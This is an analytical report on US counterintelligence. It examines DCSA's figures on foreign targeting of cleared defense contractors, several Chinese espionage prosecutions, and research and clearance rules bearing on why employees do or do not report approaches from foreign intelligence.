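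East Asia's share of incidents looks steady, but the proportion of incidents with no known origin fell. The regional shares add up to only about 85 percent in 2018, compared with 99 percent in 2021. Among incidents with a known region, East Asia's share fell from roughly 47 percent in 2018 to 43 percent in 2019 and 38 percent in 2021. Better tracing of hackers or a change in what contractors reported could explain part of that fall.

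No comparable figure for résumés exists for 2016 because the Defense Security Service then counted "academic solicitation" and "seeking employment" separately. By fiscal 2017, its *Summary of FY17 Industry Reporting* listed a single method called résumé submission. The two old categories combined might not match the new one, since requests to review a paper or consult a professor now count as exploitation of experts.

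DCSA's lists of contact methods have separate entries for academic and professional résumés, so a résumé sent as an email attachment may not count as email. Email's 41 percent share for 2018 also excludes phishing, which made up another 9 percent.

When DCSA announced the 2026 edition, it said that adversaries "increasingly" use résumés and described a "significant shift" from purely technical attacks toward human-focused tactics. Its earlier figures only partly support this. Résumés made up a smaller share in 2024 than in 2021, although their share may have risen since the previous edition. Cyber operations were only 17 percent of incidents in 2018, so most reported approaches already went through people. The exploitation of experts changed more clearly, at least doubling its share between 2018 and 2024. The engineer's consulting offer belongs to that category.

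Some of the year-to-year changes probably have little to do with foreign intentions. Incidents involving business dealings rose by 126 percent between 2018 and 2019, with a large increase in those during foreign visits. Foreign services may have changed tactics that quickly, but contractors may also have started reporting visits more diligently. In fiscal 2021 the same category fell by 9 percent for the Near East, which DCSA attributed largely to pandemic travel restrictions.

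### Résumés and the counting of regions

DCSA defines résumé submission as foreign people applying for academic or professional posts that would give them access to protected information, to the benefit of a foreign entity. Analysts can identify the access from the job description, but they usually have to infer the benefit.

Two cases from the fiscal 2021 edition show how much the evidence varies. A student from East Asia applied for a postdoctoral post at an American university that was doing classified software research for the Defense Department. The student's government scholarship required regular progress reports to an embassy or consulate, a pledge of loyalty, and a return home for at least two years. These terms gave that government some control over the student, whatever the student intended. In the other case, a person from South or Central Asia applied repeatedly, over several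 months, for information technology jobs at a company that makes a space communications system for the US military. DCSA mentions no government connection, and someone who simply needed a job would also apply repeatedly.

Some of the résumés were legitimate. The agency acknowledges that most Near Eastern students in the United States are there for legitimate reasons, and that economic and personal pressures lead people to look for study and work outside the region.

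The regional ranking is misleading because regions differ in how many people apply for American jobs and degrees. Suppose one region sends a contractor 1,000 applications and another sends 100, and the contractor reports 1 percent of each. The first region appears ten times as active, although its applicants were no more likely to arouse suspicion. To compare the regions, DCSA would need the number of applications from each, which its public editions don't give.

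In fiscal 2021, résumés made up 66 percent of incidents from South and Central Asia, 50 percent of those from the Near East, and 23 percent of those from East Asia and the Pacific. Removing all résumés lowers South and Central Asia's share of incidents from 15 percent to about 8 and the Near East's from 23 percent to about 17, and raises East Asia's from 38 percent to about 44. This overcorrects, since some of those applicants may have been collectors. East Asia still ranks first without job applicants, but the positions of the other two regions depend heavily on them.

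The affiliation figures have the same weakness. "Individual" was the largest affiliation in fiscal 2021, at nearly half of all incidents, mainly because of résumés, but it was below 17 percent in fiscal 2018. DCSA's "individual" category covers people who seek technology for money or "ostensibly for academic or research purposes", while its "government-affiliated" category covers universities that a foreign government funds. A doctoral student at a state university could fit either, and in 2021 DCSA put a number of researchers from state-funded universities under "individual". A shift between the two labels may therefore reflect how analysts coded students.

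### What training does to the figures

Employees are more likely to report what they have learned to look for. Suppose foreign services approach a group of companies 100 times through résumés and 100 times during business visits, and staff report 20 of each, so résumés make up half of the reports. The companies then train staff to spot suspicious résumés. The next year, staff report 40 of the résumés but still only 20 of the approaches made during visits. Résumés now make up two-thirds of the reports, even though the foreign services have not changed their behavior.

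With the 2026 edition, DCSA launched a campaign called "Your Work is Their Target" and urged contractors to update their training to cover the tactics it had just ranked highest. The campaign is a reasonable response to a real threat, but it makes the next edition harder to interpret. If reports of résumés and consulting offers rise again, the cause could be the campaign or an increase in targeting. Comparing contractors that had adopted the new training with similar ones that had not would help separate the two explanations.

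Some approaches are also easier to report than others. A résumé arrives in writing, with a name and often a nationality, at an office that handles applications every day, while a foreign visitor's odd question in conversation leaves no record unless the engineer recognizes it as odd and remembers it. Staff probably miss more of the conversations, so approaches made in person may be a larger share of the total than they are in the reports.

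### Which technologies, and how much interest in AI

The agency sorts targeted technologies into about 30 categories, such as aeronautic systems, electronics and radars. Analysts could not identify a technology in 49 percent of incidents in fiscal 2018 and 42 percent in 2019. The regional tables for fiscal 2021 imply that this share had fallen to at most about 10 percent. That drop would have raised the shares of most named technologies even if collectors' interests had stayed the same.

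Software's share of incidents rose by more than this can explain. It was 2 percent in 2018 and 3 percent in 2019. In 2021, software, electronics, and military communications and computing together accounted for 40 percent, and software was again among the most sought-after technologies in the newest edition. Résumés may account for some of the rise, because most of the South and Central Asian applicants in 2021 were seeking jobs at companies that develop software and communications equipment. The technology recorded may therefore reflect where the vacancies were.

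"Services" also ranks high in the newest edition, but it was not on the technology list in 2018, when DCSA noted separately that such incidents made up less than 1 percent. By 2021 the list had a category for services and other products not covered elsewhere, so the later high ranking does not show growth from the 2018 figure.

AI does not have a category of its own. The fiscal 2018 edition calls it "a highly targeted software", but AI appears in only 11 percent of the software incidents, which were 2 percent of the total, so it accounts for about 0.2 percent of all incidents, or roughly a dozen. Modeling and simulation software appeared in more than twice as many. The 2022 edition lists AI software among the technologies that some East Asian entities sought because they could not produce them at home, but it gives no count. The announcement of the newest edition names software but does not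 mention AI.

These figures could considerably understate foreign interest in AI. An attempt to buy advanced chips would count as electronics, and questions about a self-guiding drone would probably count as aeronautics. AI developers outside the cleared program have no duty to report to DCSA. The editions show that foreign entities sought AI from cleared contractors as early as 2018, but they don't show whether that interest has grown since.

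### Individual cases and missing reports

The individual cases in the editions are often better evidence than the percentages. In May 2021 a company from Europe or Eurasia tried to buy microelectronics from a cleared contractor, which refused because the stated end user had ties to a foreign military. The company then named a different end user. Days later, another company from the region asked a contractor's European representative for the same quantity of the same component. Each request might have passed for ordinary business, but together they suggest one buyer trying several routes. Other sellers can watch for this pattern without knowing how common it is.

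DCSA says it cannot estimate in its public editions how much foreign targeting goes unnoticed or unreported. A classified companion assessment may give a fuller picture, but most contractors' staff will never see it. In the fiscal 2018 edition, DCSA notes that every suspicious contact report is also a success for the facility that noticed and reported the approach. A technology's ranking can therefore depend on how alert its makers are, as well as on how often it is targeted. In 2018 contractors reported no targeting of synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. Foreign services may have had no interest in it that year, or the companies working on it may not have known what to look for.

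## Espionage cases in which an approach was or was not reported

Court records describe individual approaches in far more detail than DCSA's percentages do, because prosecutors have to set out who made contact, what they paid and what the defendant hid. The seven American cases here all involve Chinese intelligence. In one, an intelligence officer promptly reported a former colleague. In the others, the people approached kept quiet, lied on official forms or disclosed only part of what had happened.

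### Ron Hansen and the colleague who reported him

Ron Rockwell Hansen was a case officer, someone who recruits and runs agents, at the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency. He resigned in 2006 and went into computer forensics, with an office in Beijing. According to the complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America vs. Ron Rockwell Hansen* (2018), his businesses lost money, his unsecured debts reached at least $150,000, and he received at least $800,000 from China starting in 2013.

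In 2015 Hansen met voluntarily with the FBI nine times, unaware that it had been investigating him since the year before. He reported that two officers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, had offered him $300,000 a year for "consulting services". He supplied names and contact details, and proposed to work against the Chinese as a double agent. He also handed over two thumb drives with classified material that he had no right to keep. At the last meeting, in December, agents told him to refuse the offer and to report any further contact from the Chinese. He kept meeting the MSS officers and never told the FBI.

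On 24 May 2016 Hansen had lunch in San Antonio with two former DIA associates. Afterward he asked one of them, a serving case officer, about the agency's sources and methods. He said that the MSS had approached him, that he had met the FBI, and that he "had to give the MSS something to keep stringing them along".

The case officer had to report the approach, even though it came from an American, an old colleague whose explanation was partly true. The officer filed a suspicious incident report and then, with DIA's approval, agreed to work with the FBI as a confidential source.

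Over the next two years Hansen told the officer more and more. In April 2018 he explained how to copy secrets without detection, and said the Chinese might pay up to $200,000 for the US military's operations plan for China. On 2 June the officer brought two documents marked secret to a meeting near the Seattle-Tacoma airport. Hansen studied them for almost two hours and took notes in which he disguised figures from them as Utah phone numbers. The FBI arrested him as he walked back to catch his flight to China.

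The FBI was already investigating Hansen before the officer reported him. By the time of the lunch, agents had searched his luggage and copied his laptop, but they had no one he trusted enough to tell what he wanted to sell. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Officer Convicted of Attempted Espionage Sentenced to 10 Years*, Hansen admitted soliciting secrets from the officer over a period that began on the day of the lunch. The conviction therefore depended heavily on the officer's report.

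Hansen contacted several other former colleagues. The complaint mentions only one report, but the FBI agent who swore to the complaint included just enough facts to justify an arrest, so the others may also have reported the contact.

### Yanjun Xu and the GE Aviation engineer

In March 2017 an official at a university in Nanjing wrote on LinkedIn to an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, who worked on composite parts for jet engines, and then invited him to give a talk. The engineer had grown up poor in a Chinese village and felt honored. He was supposed to ask GE for permission but didn't, and he told The New York Times, for *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China's Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023), that GE would have refused. Nothing in the invitation pointed to espionage, but GE would have learned of the approach if he had asked.

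According to the federal appeals court's decision in *United States v. Xu* (6th Cir. 2024), the engineer copied five export-controlled GE training files to his own computer before he left. In Nanjing he met Yanjun Xu, an MSS officer in charge of acquiring foreign aviation technology, who said he worked for a science association. The engineer gave his talk, declined to answer a question about GE's designs, and accepted $3,500 in cash for his fare and fee. When the projector failed, he let a university employee plug a USB drive into the laptop that held the files, according to WCPO's *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*.

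The FBI, the prosecutors and GE have all declined to say how they learned of the trip. They may have learned of it from a co-worker's report, the cash he was carrying or surveillance of Xu, so the case is not evidence that staff reporting works.

On 1 November 2017 GE collected hard disks and laptops from the engineer's group, calling it a computer security review, and then summoned him to meet its security officers. FBI agents questioned him for nearly eight hours before he admitted wrongdoing, according to case agent Bradley Hull in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026). They then offered him the chance to help them pursue the people who had targeted him, and he later signed a non-prosecution agreement.

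Hull's team wrote a branching script in English and Mandarin, which the engineer followed when messages arrived late at night. The script began with an offer to give another talk at Chinese New Year. The FBI chose the date because the university would be empty, which gave the official there a reason to pass the engineer on to Xu. When Xu asked for design information in January 2018, the engineer emailed him a two-page GE document with a label warning that it was proprietary. GE's experts had approved the document, as they did everything he sent.

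Xu agreed to meet in Europe. The FBI steered him to Brussels, partly because Belgium's law on economic espionage resembled the American one, which would make extradition easier. Belgian police arrested him there on 1 April 2018.

The engineer avoided prosecution but lost his job. If he had told GE about the invitation in March, the company would presumably have stopped the trip, and he would have had no downloaded files to explain. The FBI might still have had a way to reach Xu.

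### Two people who hid their contacts: Candace Claiborne and Shapour Moinian

Candace Claiborne, a State Department employee with a Top Secret clearance, dealt with two Chinese agents over several years. They gave her tens of thousands of dollars in benefits, and she gave them internal State Department documents. She should have reported them as soon as she suspected they were agents. According to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-State Department employee pleads guilty to conspiring with Chinese intelligence agents*, she deliberately omitted the contacts when she renewed her clearance in 2014 and hid them from investigators.

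The FBI then sent an undercover agent, posing as a Chinese intelligence officer, to her home in Washington. She invited him in and never reported the visit, which gave prosecutors evidence that her earlier omissions were not due to forgetfulness.

Shapour Moinian, a former Army helicopter pilot, was working for a defense contractor in San Diego in 2016 when a supposed recruiter at a technical services company in China began messaging him (Military Times, 2022). A paid offer from abroad to someone with his access was reportable then, but he instead sold information about aviation projects to the Chinese. They paid him partly in cash and partly through his stepdaughter's bank account in South Korea, according to Defense Mirror's *Ex U S Army Helicopter Pilot Found Guilty of Spying*, and he collected about $22,000 on one trip to Hong Kong.

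Moinian had two more chances to disclose the contacts on his clearance questionnaires. In July 2017 and March 2020, he stated that he had no close or continuing contact with foreign nationals and that no foreign national had offered him a job. His contacts, like Claiborne's, stayed hidden through a clearance review, which relies heavily on what people disclose.

### Kevin Mallory told part of the story

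The former CIA officer Kevin Mallory was short of money when a recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn in early 2017. He no longer held a clearance, so the reporting rules for clearance holders did not apply to him. In March and April he flew to Shanghai to meet an intelligence officer who called himself Michael Yang.

Mallory then asked old contacts to put him in touch with the CIA. In May he told the agency's security staff, and later the FBI, that he had met people he believed to be Chinese intelligence officers and that they had given him a special phone. He let FBI agents look at the phone, which still held messages he had apparently expected to disappear. In them he discussed payment for documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ex-CIA Man Gets 20 Years for Handing China Secrets* (2019) reports that he was paid $25,000 and that the documents included information on CIA informants.

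His defense was that he had been trying to expose the Chinese officers, and the jury rejected it. If he had told the CIA about the LinkedIn message before flying to Shanghai, he would have been making an ordinary report of an approach. By May he had scanned secret documents, so he could not describe the contact fully without admitting a crime.

### Two recent military cases

Korbein Schultz was an Army intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance. A client who claimed to work for a foreign consulting firm found him through a freelance work website and, according to prosecutors, paid him $200 for a paper on lessons from the war in Ukraine for the defense of Taiwan. The client then asked for more sensitive material. Schultz supplied dozens of military documents and received about $42,000. His case closely resembles that of the invented radar engineer, and he should have reported the client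 before writing the first paper.

In February 2022, a man posing as a naval enthusiast contacted Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the amphibious assault ship USS *Essex*, on social media. Within days, Wei told a friend in the Navy that this was obviously espionage. The friend advised him to delete the contact. Wei instead moved the conversation to another encrypted app, and over the next 18 months he sold photographs, ship locations and technical manuals for more than $12,000.

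Probably few defendants have recognized an approach as quickly as Wei did. Training that only teaches people to spot a recruiter would not have helped him, because he had already spotted one. Following his friend's advice would have ended the contact but left the Navy unaware that somebody was recruiting on the *Essex*. The friend also had something to report once it was clear that Wei might continue.

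### When concealment becomes a crime

| Defendant | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen | Attempting to gather or deliver defense information | 10 years |
| Xu | Conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets | 20 years |
| Claiborne | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | 40 months and a $40,000 fine |
| Moinian | Acting as an agent of China; false statements | 20 months |
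| Mallory | Conspiracy to deliver defense information; false statements | 20 years |
| Schultz | Conspiracy to disclose defense information; export offenses; bribery | 7 years (April 2025) |
| Wei | Espionage, conspiracy and export offenses | 16 years and 8 months (January 2026) |

The judge sentenced Hansen to well under the 15 years in his plea agreement. Xu's conviction stands, but President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange with China.

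Prosecutors mainly use two federal laws against people who hide contacts. The false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to the federal government about something material, meaning capable of influencing its decision. Each count usually carries up to five years in prison. A false "no" on a clearance questionnaire is enough, even if the applicant never passed on a secret. Prosecutors first charged Moinian only with such lies and added the foreign-agent charge later.

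The law also covers anyone who conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". Failing to file a report does not easily fit that wording. In 2008 a federal appeals court in Washington overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a government official, because no sufficiently specific rule had required him to disclose the facts. SEAD 3 imposes a specific duty to report, but a prosecutor would still have to prove a trick, scheme, or device.

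The conspiracy law, 18 U.S.C. § 371, applies when two or more people agree to defraud the United States and at least one of them acts on the agreement. Defrauding includes obstructing the government's lawful work by deceit, even if the government loses no money. The maximum sentence is again five years. Claiborne deceived the government by lying to investigators and hiding her contacts and gifts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Employee Sentenced for Conspiring with Chinese Agents*. Prosecutors did not charge her with espionage, and the conspiracy charge did not require proof that the documents she handed over were classified.

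A civilian whose only wrongdoing is failing to report a contact will usually face the loss of a clearance rather than prosecution, but Defense Department rules allow service members to be court-martialed for failing to report certain foreign contacts.

A partly true report can be legally worse than none. Staying silent breaks an administrative rule, but an employee who tells an investigator about the recruiter and denies taking the money has made a false statement, which is a crime. Mallory was convicted of making false statements in his interview with the FBI. An employee who has already taken money or passed something on has good reason to see a lawyer before the interview, but should still report soon afterward.

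Claiborne's and Moinian's sentences do not show how severely courts punish concealment by itself. Claiborne's was twice as long, although Moinian had admitted acting as a Chinese agent as well as lying. Officials did not say how much of Moinian's sentence, if any, was for the lies (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

### What prosecutions leave out

An approach that an employee reports after the first message seldom leads to a court case, because the employee has committed no crime and the recruiter is usually abroad and using a false name. Arresting Xu took months of scripted messages and help from another country's police. Most early reports end up in a government database, and the public never hears of them.

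Prosecuted espionage cases don't show how often employees fail to report an approach. Suppose recruiters write to 1,000 cleared engineers. Of these, 900 ignore the message, 90 report it and 10 take the money, and the FBI catches three of those 10. All three defendants in the newspapers failed to report, although 90 other engineers reported the message. The prosecuted cases also leave out the seven who were not caught.

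It is also a mistake to infer spying from an unreported contact just because spies hide theirs. If 1,000 clearance holders leave a harmless foreign friend off their forms and ten hide contact with an intelligence officer, about 99 percent of those who concealed a contact are not spies. An FSO who discovers an undisclosed friendship should ask about it before assuming espionage.

Hull said that the FBI found more than 2,000 contacts in Xu's devices, and that the vast majority of Western aviation companies had at least one person among them. The list included both paid sources and ordinary acquaintances in Chinese industry, so it is not a count of recruits. Hull would not say how many cases it led to. Some of the people on it may have turned Xu down or told their employers, but no public record would show this.

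Successful reports also tend to stay secret. Hansen's former colleague worked with the FBI for two years, and the public learned of the report only because Hansen was charged. If Hansen had lost interest after the lunch in San Antonio, the report would probably still be in a file at DIA. Security officers who train staff only with court cases will teach them that contact with a foreign service ends in prison. They could also use anonymized reports from their own files in which an employee forwarded a message and went back to work.

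## Why employees report approaches or stay silent

Jinchao Wei told a friend within days that the man messaging him was a spy, yet neither of them told the Navy. To report an approach, an employee must notice something odd, interpret it as a possible threat, know the duty to report and where to go, judge the consequences, and then write or call. The table shows what can stop someone at each step.

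| Step | Approach report | Co-worker report |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The message looks like ordinary business | Colleagues rarely see each other, or see only part of the conduct |
| Interpret | The offer is flattering, or the client seems real | An innocent explanation is at hand |
| Know the duty and channel | Nobody has mentioned secrets, so no rule seems to apply | Staff don't know whether drinking or debt counts |
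| Judge the consequences | The employee fears suspicion, or has already taken money | The employee fears ruining a colleague, or retaliation |
| Act | The contact goes quiet and the matter slips | A supervisor deals with it informally |

### What stops people reporting a colleague

Most research on reporting is about colleagues' conduct, and much of it came from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department closed on 1 October 2024, according to OPA's *Personnel Security*. PERSEREC's main interview study, *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), drew on interviews with 45 security and management staff at 20 federal agencies. It also used six focus groups, with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees, at two military installations and an intelligence agency. Security staff at each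 site invited the participants, so people who distrusted the security office may have been missing.

The managers said that self-reports were the most common, followed by reports from supervisors, and that co-workers hardly ever reported anyone. These were impressions, since none of the agencies kept figures, but file reviews that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite support them. In 864 cases from fiscal 1998 that ended in a revoked clearance, co-workers supplied at most about 1 percent of the damaging information. Supervisors supplied 13 percent in military cases and 4 or 5 percent in civilian and contractor cases.

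Co-workers also rarely gave relevant information when investigators questioned them directly. In 4,721 reinvestigation files from four agencies, they did so in only 1 to 3 percent of the cases in which they were a source. Ex-spouses did so in 16 to 29 percent, although investigators rarely interviewed them. Most clearance holders probably have nothing serious to hide, so the low figure does not prove that co-workers withheld information.

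Colleagues sometimes see suspicious conduct and misread it. Co-workers of Jerry Whitworth, a member of the Walker spy ring in the US Navy, saw him copy a sensitive communications line without authorization. They also saw classified papers in his locker and knew he took such papers home. They assumed he was keeping his work current, and nobody reported him before his arrest.

People report more readily when the conduct is plainly serious. In a 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees, 35 percent of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal gain reported it. Only 23 people had seen bribes or kickbacks, but 78 percent of them reported it. In the focus groups, one supervisor said that everyone in the room would report a real threat, while another guessed that 100 cases of drinking or emotional trouble go unreported for every one reported.

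The regulation then in force required employees to report information "with potentially serious security significance", but it did not make clear whether a colleague's drinking counted. Some employees did not know that they had a security manager.

Those who did know worried about what would happen to the person they reported. "With Security, it's the death penalty!" one supervisor joked. Another said the security office was the quickest way to get rid of someone, because human resources could take years. Employees also feared for themselves, with some reason. In the 1992 survey, about two-fifths of the federal employees who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation or threats of it. Supervisors often kept control by counseling troubled employees themselves, which may have been kinder but left the security office no record to connect with other reports.

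Two scholars who reviewed the literature for PERSEREC in 2001 disagreed about how much employers can increase reporting. Robert Giacalone thought that clearer rules, and training that explained why a behavior mattered to national security, could increase it slightly. Theodore Sarbin argued that people learn from childhood not to inform on their friends, and that directives were unlikely to overcome this except for flagrant violations. The survey figures fit both views, since they show that people report what they consider serious. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013), who studied workplaces in general, add that employees unsure of the risk look to those around them for guidance. They argue that a supervisor's good example encourages reporting more when co-workers also behave ethically.

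*Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers* (Wood, Crawford and Lang, 2005) compared the overlapping policies on reporting. To reduce what employees are asked to report, PERSEREC then drew up a short list of serious behaviors that take little or no speculation to recognize. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center still recommends the list in *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia*, reasoning that judgment calls lead to indecision or silence.

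Later work has kept the same aim. In December 2025, the Behavioral Threat Analysis Center's *Objective Reporting* asked for objective rather than subjective reports, so that analysts could track changes in behavior more reliably. MITRE's *Supervisors as a Security Sensor* describes role-specific guides to stresses and worrying conduct, which MITRE builds from interviews with at least 20 people in each role and their supervisors. Both may improve what supervisors and colleagues report, but neither addresses the fear that a report will harm someone.

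### How many reports go missing

*Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) was PERSEREC's first measurement of how often reportable events go unreported. The researchers took events recorded in other Defense Department databases, mostly from 2014 to 2017, and checked whether the department's system for security incidents had a matching entry under a relevant guideline within one, two or six months.

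| Event on record elsewhere | Share with no matching security report |
|---|---|
| Alleged sexual assaults | 82–92% |
| Criminal investigations | 66–73% |
| Positive drug tests | 91–98% |
| Arrests | 86–93% |
| Discharges for drug use | 65–99% |

These figures measure failures to pass on known incidents, not silence among colleagues. A laboratory identifies a positive drug test, so no colleague has to notice or interpret anything. Somebody still had to tell the security manager, who had to enter the incident, and the process usually failed at one of these steps. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommend feeding the databases directly into the security system. They also question whether security manager should be a part-time duty, as it often is. Some entries may exist under an unexpected guideline or date, so the true rates of non-reporting could be lower, but they would still not be low.

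The study does not apply to most foreign contacts. Dickerhoof and colleagues explain that no operational database records foreign roommates, and that unreported blackmail would be hard to find unless a friend mentioned it during a reinvestigation.

### The thinner evidence on approach reports

PERSEREC's *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs* (1998), a study of threat briefings covering 31 executive branch agencies, comes closest to testing approach reporting. Researchers surveyed 1,401 people who had just heard a briefing, observed 61 sessions, and interviewed 60 senior contractor representatives. Of those surveyed, 74 percent rated the briefers and their information excellent or above average. Audiences almost always learned how to recognize signs of foreign interest.

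Many of the printed materials and videos did not clearly explain how and when to report suspicious activity or why reporting mattered. An employee could learn to spot a recruiter without learning whom to call. The surveys measured what audiences thought right after the session, but nobody followed up to see whether they reported a real approach.

Findings on why employees report co-workers apply only partly to approaches by recruiters. The recruiter is usually a stranger, so reporting one doesn't betray a friend or break a rule against informing. But the report also draws attention to the employee who makes it, because the security office will ask why the recruiter chose her, how she replied and whether she took money. Loyalty and retaliation therefore probably matter less than they do in reports about co-workers, and embarrassment and self-protection more. When the recruiter is a friend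 or former colleague, as at Ron Hansen's lunch in San Antonio, both sets of concerns apply.

Court records show people stopping at different steps. The GE Aviation engineer did not see his invitation as an approach. Wei recognized that he was being approached. His friend advised him to delete the contact, which suggests that the friend saw the matter as Wei's private problem.

### Does reporting harm a clearance?

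The Security Executive Agent's SEAD 4 sets out a single list of official criteria for everyone who needs access to classified information or holds a sensitive position. Its 13 guidelines have applied to contractors' cases since 8 June 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which now includes them. Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that may reduce it. Officials weigh these conditions together and must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

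Guideline B, on foreign influence, concerns foreign contacts or interests that could divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure. It gives employees some reason to fear reporting. Evidence that people from a foreign country are trying to make an employee more vulnerable to exploitation can raise a concern, and a report of an approach may contain such evidence. But prompt reporting counts in the employee's favor, as do deep ties to the United States and contact so casual and infrequent that it creates little risk.

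Guideline E, on personal conduct, is mostly about honesty. Deliberately leaving relevant facts off a clearance questionnaire raises a concern, and so does hiding conduct that a foreign service could use for blackmail. A prompt, good-faith effort to correct an omission can reduce the concern, but only if the person makes it before being confronted with the facts.

The effect of a report therefore depends heavily on what it contains. If the radar engineer forwards the $400 offer unanswered, an official applying SEAD 4 has almost nothing to hold against her and one explicit point in her favor. If she discloses a close friendship with a foreign official, the friendship may cause her trouble, but if the government learned of it another way, she would face the same concern plus one about concealment. If she reports after the third request and admits she sold non-public information, she is disclosing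 her own misconduct, so coming forward helps her but may not save her clearance.

A review can still be hard on the employee. Officials may ask for more information, and under SEAD 4 they should consider whether to suspend the employee's eligibility while they decide. A contractor may have no unclassified work to offer an employee whose eligibility is suspended. Even if officials find no concern, the employee may regret having reported.

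Published decisions show that foreign ties do not by themselves disqualify an applicant. In a case reported by the Department of Defense (2017), the department sent an applicant with ties to Afghanistan a statement of its concerns under Guideline B. The applicant answered within three weeks and asked for a hearing, and the judge granted access to sensitive information. The case did not involve a clearance, but the department applied the same guideline it uses for clearances. In the appeal board's 2024 decision, by contrast, the man lost because he had not told his new employer that he had resumed a relationship he once reported.

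Two decisions cannot establish how often employees who report come to harm. Reading more decisions would not help much because, as with prosecutions, a report that led only to a short conversation leaves no published case.

Overall denial figures are reassuring but too broad to show whether reporting an approach puts an employee's clearance at risk. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article on a clearance job board, describes a count of about 1,744 final letters denying or revoking eligibility, or 0.22 percent of the cases in the official total. The article warns that the total mixes clearance work with checks for other purposes, so the percentage is not a denial rate for applicants. The figures also don't separate people who reported a foreign contact from everyone else. An agency could measure the risk by comparing clearance holders who reported an approach with similar colleagues who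 did not, and publishing how many in each group lost access within, say, two years.

### Employees with family abroad

Henderson (2019), a clearance consultant, notes that Guideline B affects many applicants, particularly naturalized citizens and people whose parents immigrated. For them, an approach report adds to a file that already contains a good deal about foreign ties.

Suppose two engineers at the same company receive the same message from a consulting firm in Shanghai. One has no relatives outside Ohio, while the other was born in Nanjing, where her parents still live. Both should report the message under the same regulation. The first engineer can expect a few questions about it. The second will probably wonder whether her report will lead officials to look again at her parents, her phone calls and her last visit home. She may also fear that a foreign service will put pressure on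 her parents if she refuses its offer.

Her worry is partly justified. Guideline B directs officials to consider who the foreign relatives are, where they live and what the government there is like, and an approach from that country makes the risk of pressure on her more concrete. But she has already disclosed her parents, and the report shows that someone approached her, not that she was disloyal. If she stayed silent, she would still have the same relatives and would also have an undisclosed contact.

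She also has more decisions to make than the Ohio engineer, who may meet one foreign national a year whose contact comes near the reporting threshold. Her cousins, former classmates and old neighbors write to her constantly, and each time a message turns to work she has to decide whether to report it. Reporting too little breaks a rule, but reporting everything makes her file look busier than a colleague's.

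Reports from colleagues can add to an employee's fear of the security office. HSToday points out that people unaware of their own biases often misread what they see, in good faith, especially when the facts are ambiguous. Someone who would ignore a phone call in English may treat the same call in Mandarin as a warning sign. If an employee has seen a colleague fall under suspicion for something like that, it is reasonable for her to fear the security office.

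Employees with family in a foreign country may be the people its intelligence service has the most reason to approach, and they also have the most reason to hesitate before reporting an approach. This is likely bad for security, but it is an argument rather than a measured finding. Wood and Marshall-Mies did not compare employees with and without relatives abroad, and the nearest evidence comes from surveys of foreign-born scientists outside classified work.

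### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic shows how much difference fear can make. Suppose an employee reports when

**believed chance that the contact is hostile × value of stopping it > effort + expected suspicion**

Suppose an employee values stopping a hostile contact at 100 on an arbitrary scale. On the same scale, she rates the drawbacks of reporting at 2 for filling in the report and 18 for the suspicion she expects. The drawbacks total 20, so she reports only if she thinks the chance that the contact is hostile exceeds 20 percent. If she expects no suspicion, the threshold falls to 2 percent.

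These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The other rows in the table change only the expected suspicion.

| Situation | Effort | Expected suspicion | She reports if the chance seems above |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts the security office completely | 2 | 0 | 2% |
| She has some doubts about it | 2 | 18 | 20% |
| Her parents live in the recruiter's country | 2 | 38 | 40% |
| She has already taken the money | 2 | 68 | 70% |

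The radar engineer has some doubts about her security office. When the first message arrives, she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it comes from a foreign service, and she says nothing. A good briefing might raise her estimate to 15 percent, but she would still say nothing. Training changes her decision only if it raises her estimate past the threshold for reporting. If the suspicion she expects fell from 18 to 10, the threshold would drop to 12 percent, and the same briefing would be enough for her to report.

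Her threshold for reporting also rises as the contact develops. By the third request she may think it 60 percent likely that the client is a spy, far above where she started. But she has now been paid twice and expects to face much more suspicion if she reports, so her threshold has risen to 70 percent and she still keeps quiet. This is one reason reports tend to come early or not at all.

The value of 100 does not show that most of the benefit of stopping a spy goes to the government and the company, while the effort and suspicion fall on the employee. She counts that benefit only as far as she cares about it. She also cannot see whether other companies have received the same message, so she will undervalue a report that would complete a pattern.

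The model leaves out a lot. Some people report out of duty without weighing the consequences, while others protect a friend whatever the odds. Shame after a first payment can stop someone from thinking about the matter at all, so it can't be treated as just another consequence to weigh. An employee may also like the extra money, or not want to bring trouble on a foreign friend who is probably innocent. The model starts only once an employee has wondered whether the contact is hostile, so it doesn't cover people like the GE engineer, who never did.

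### Whether penalties make people report

In expert interviews summarized by PERSEREC (2019), some security professionals said that the Defense Department did not hold people accountable enough for failing to report, and that this may contribute to underreporting. On this view, employees' fear of suspicion is real but ordinary, and the remedy is stronger consequences for not reporting.

There is some evidence that the threat of a penalty prompts employees to report. The managers whom Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed said that self-reports often arrive just before a reinvestigation, when people are about to face direct questions and a lie would be a crime. This suggests that at least some employees knew the rule and waited until staying silent became risky. A penalty can also protect the person who reports, because telling a colleague "I had to, or I'd lose my own clearance" is easier than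 admitting to a choice.

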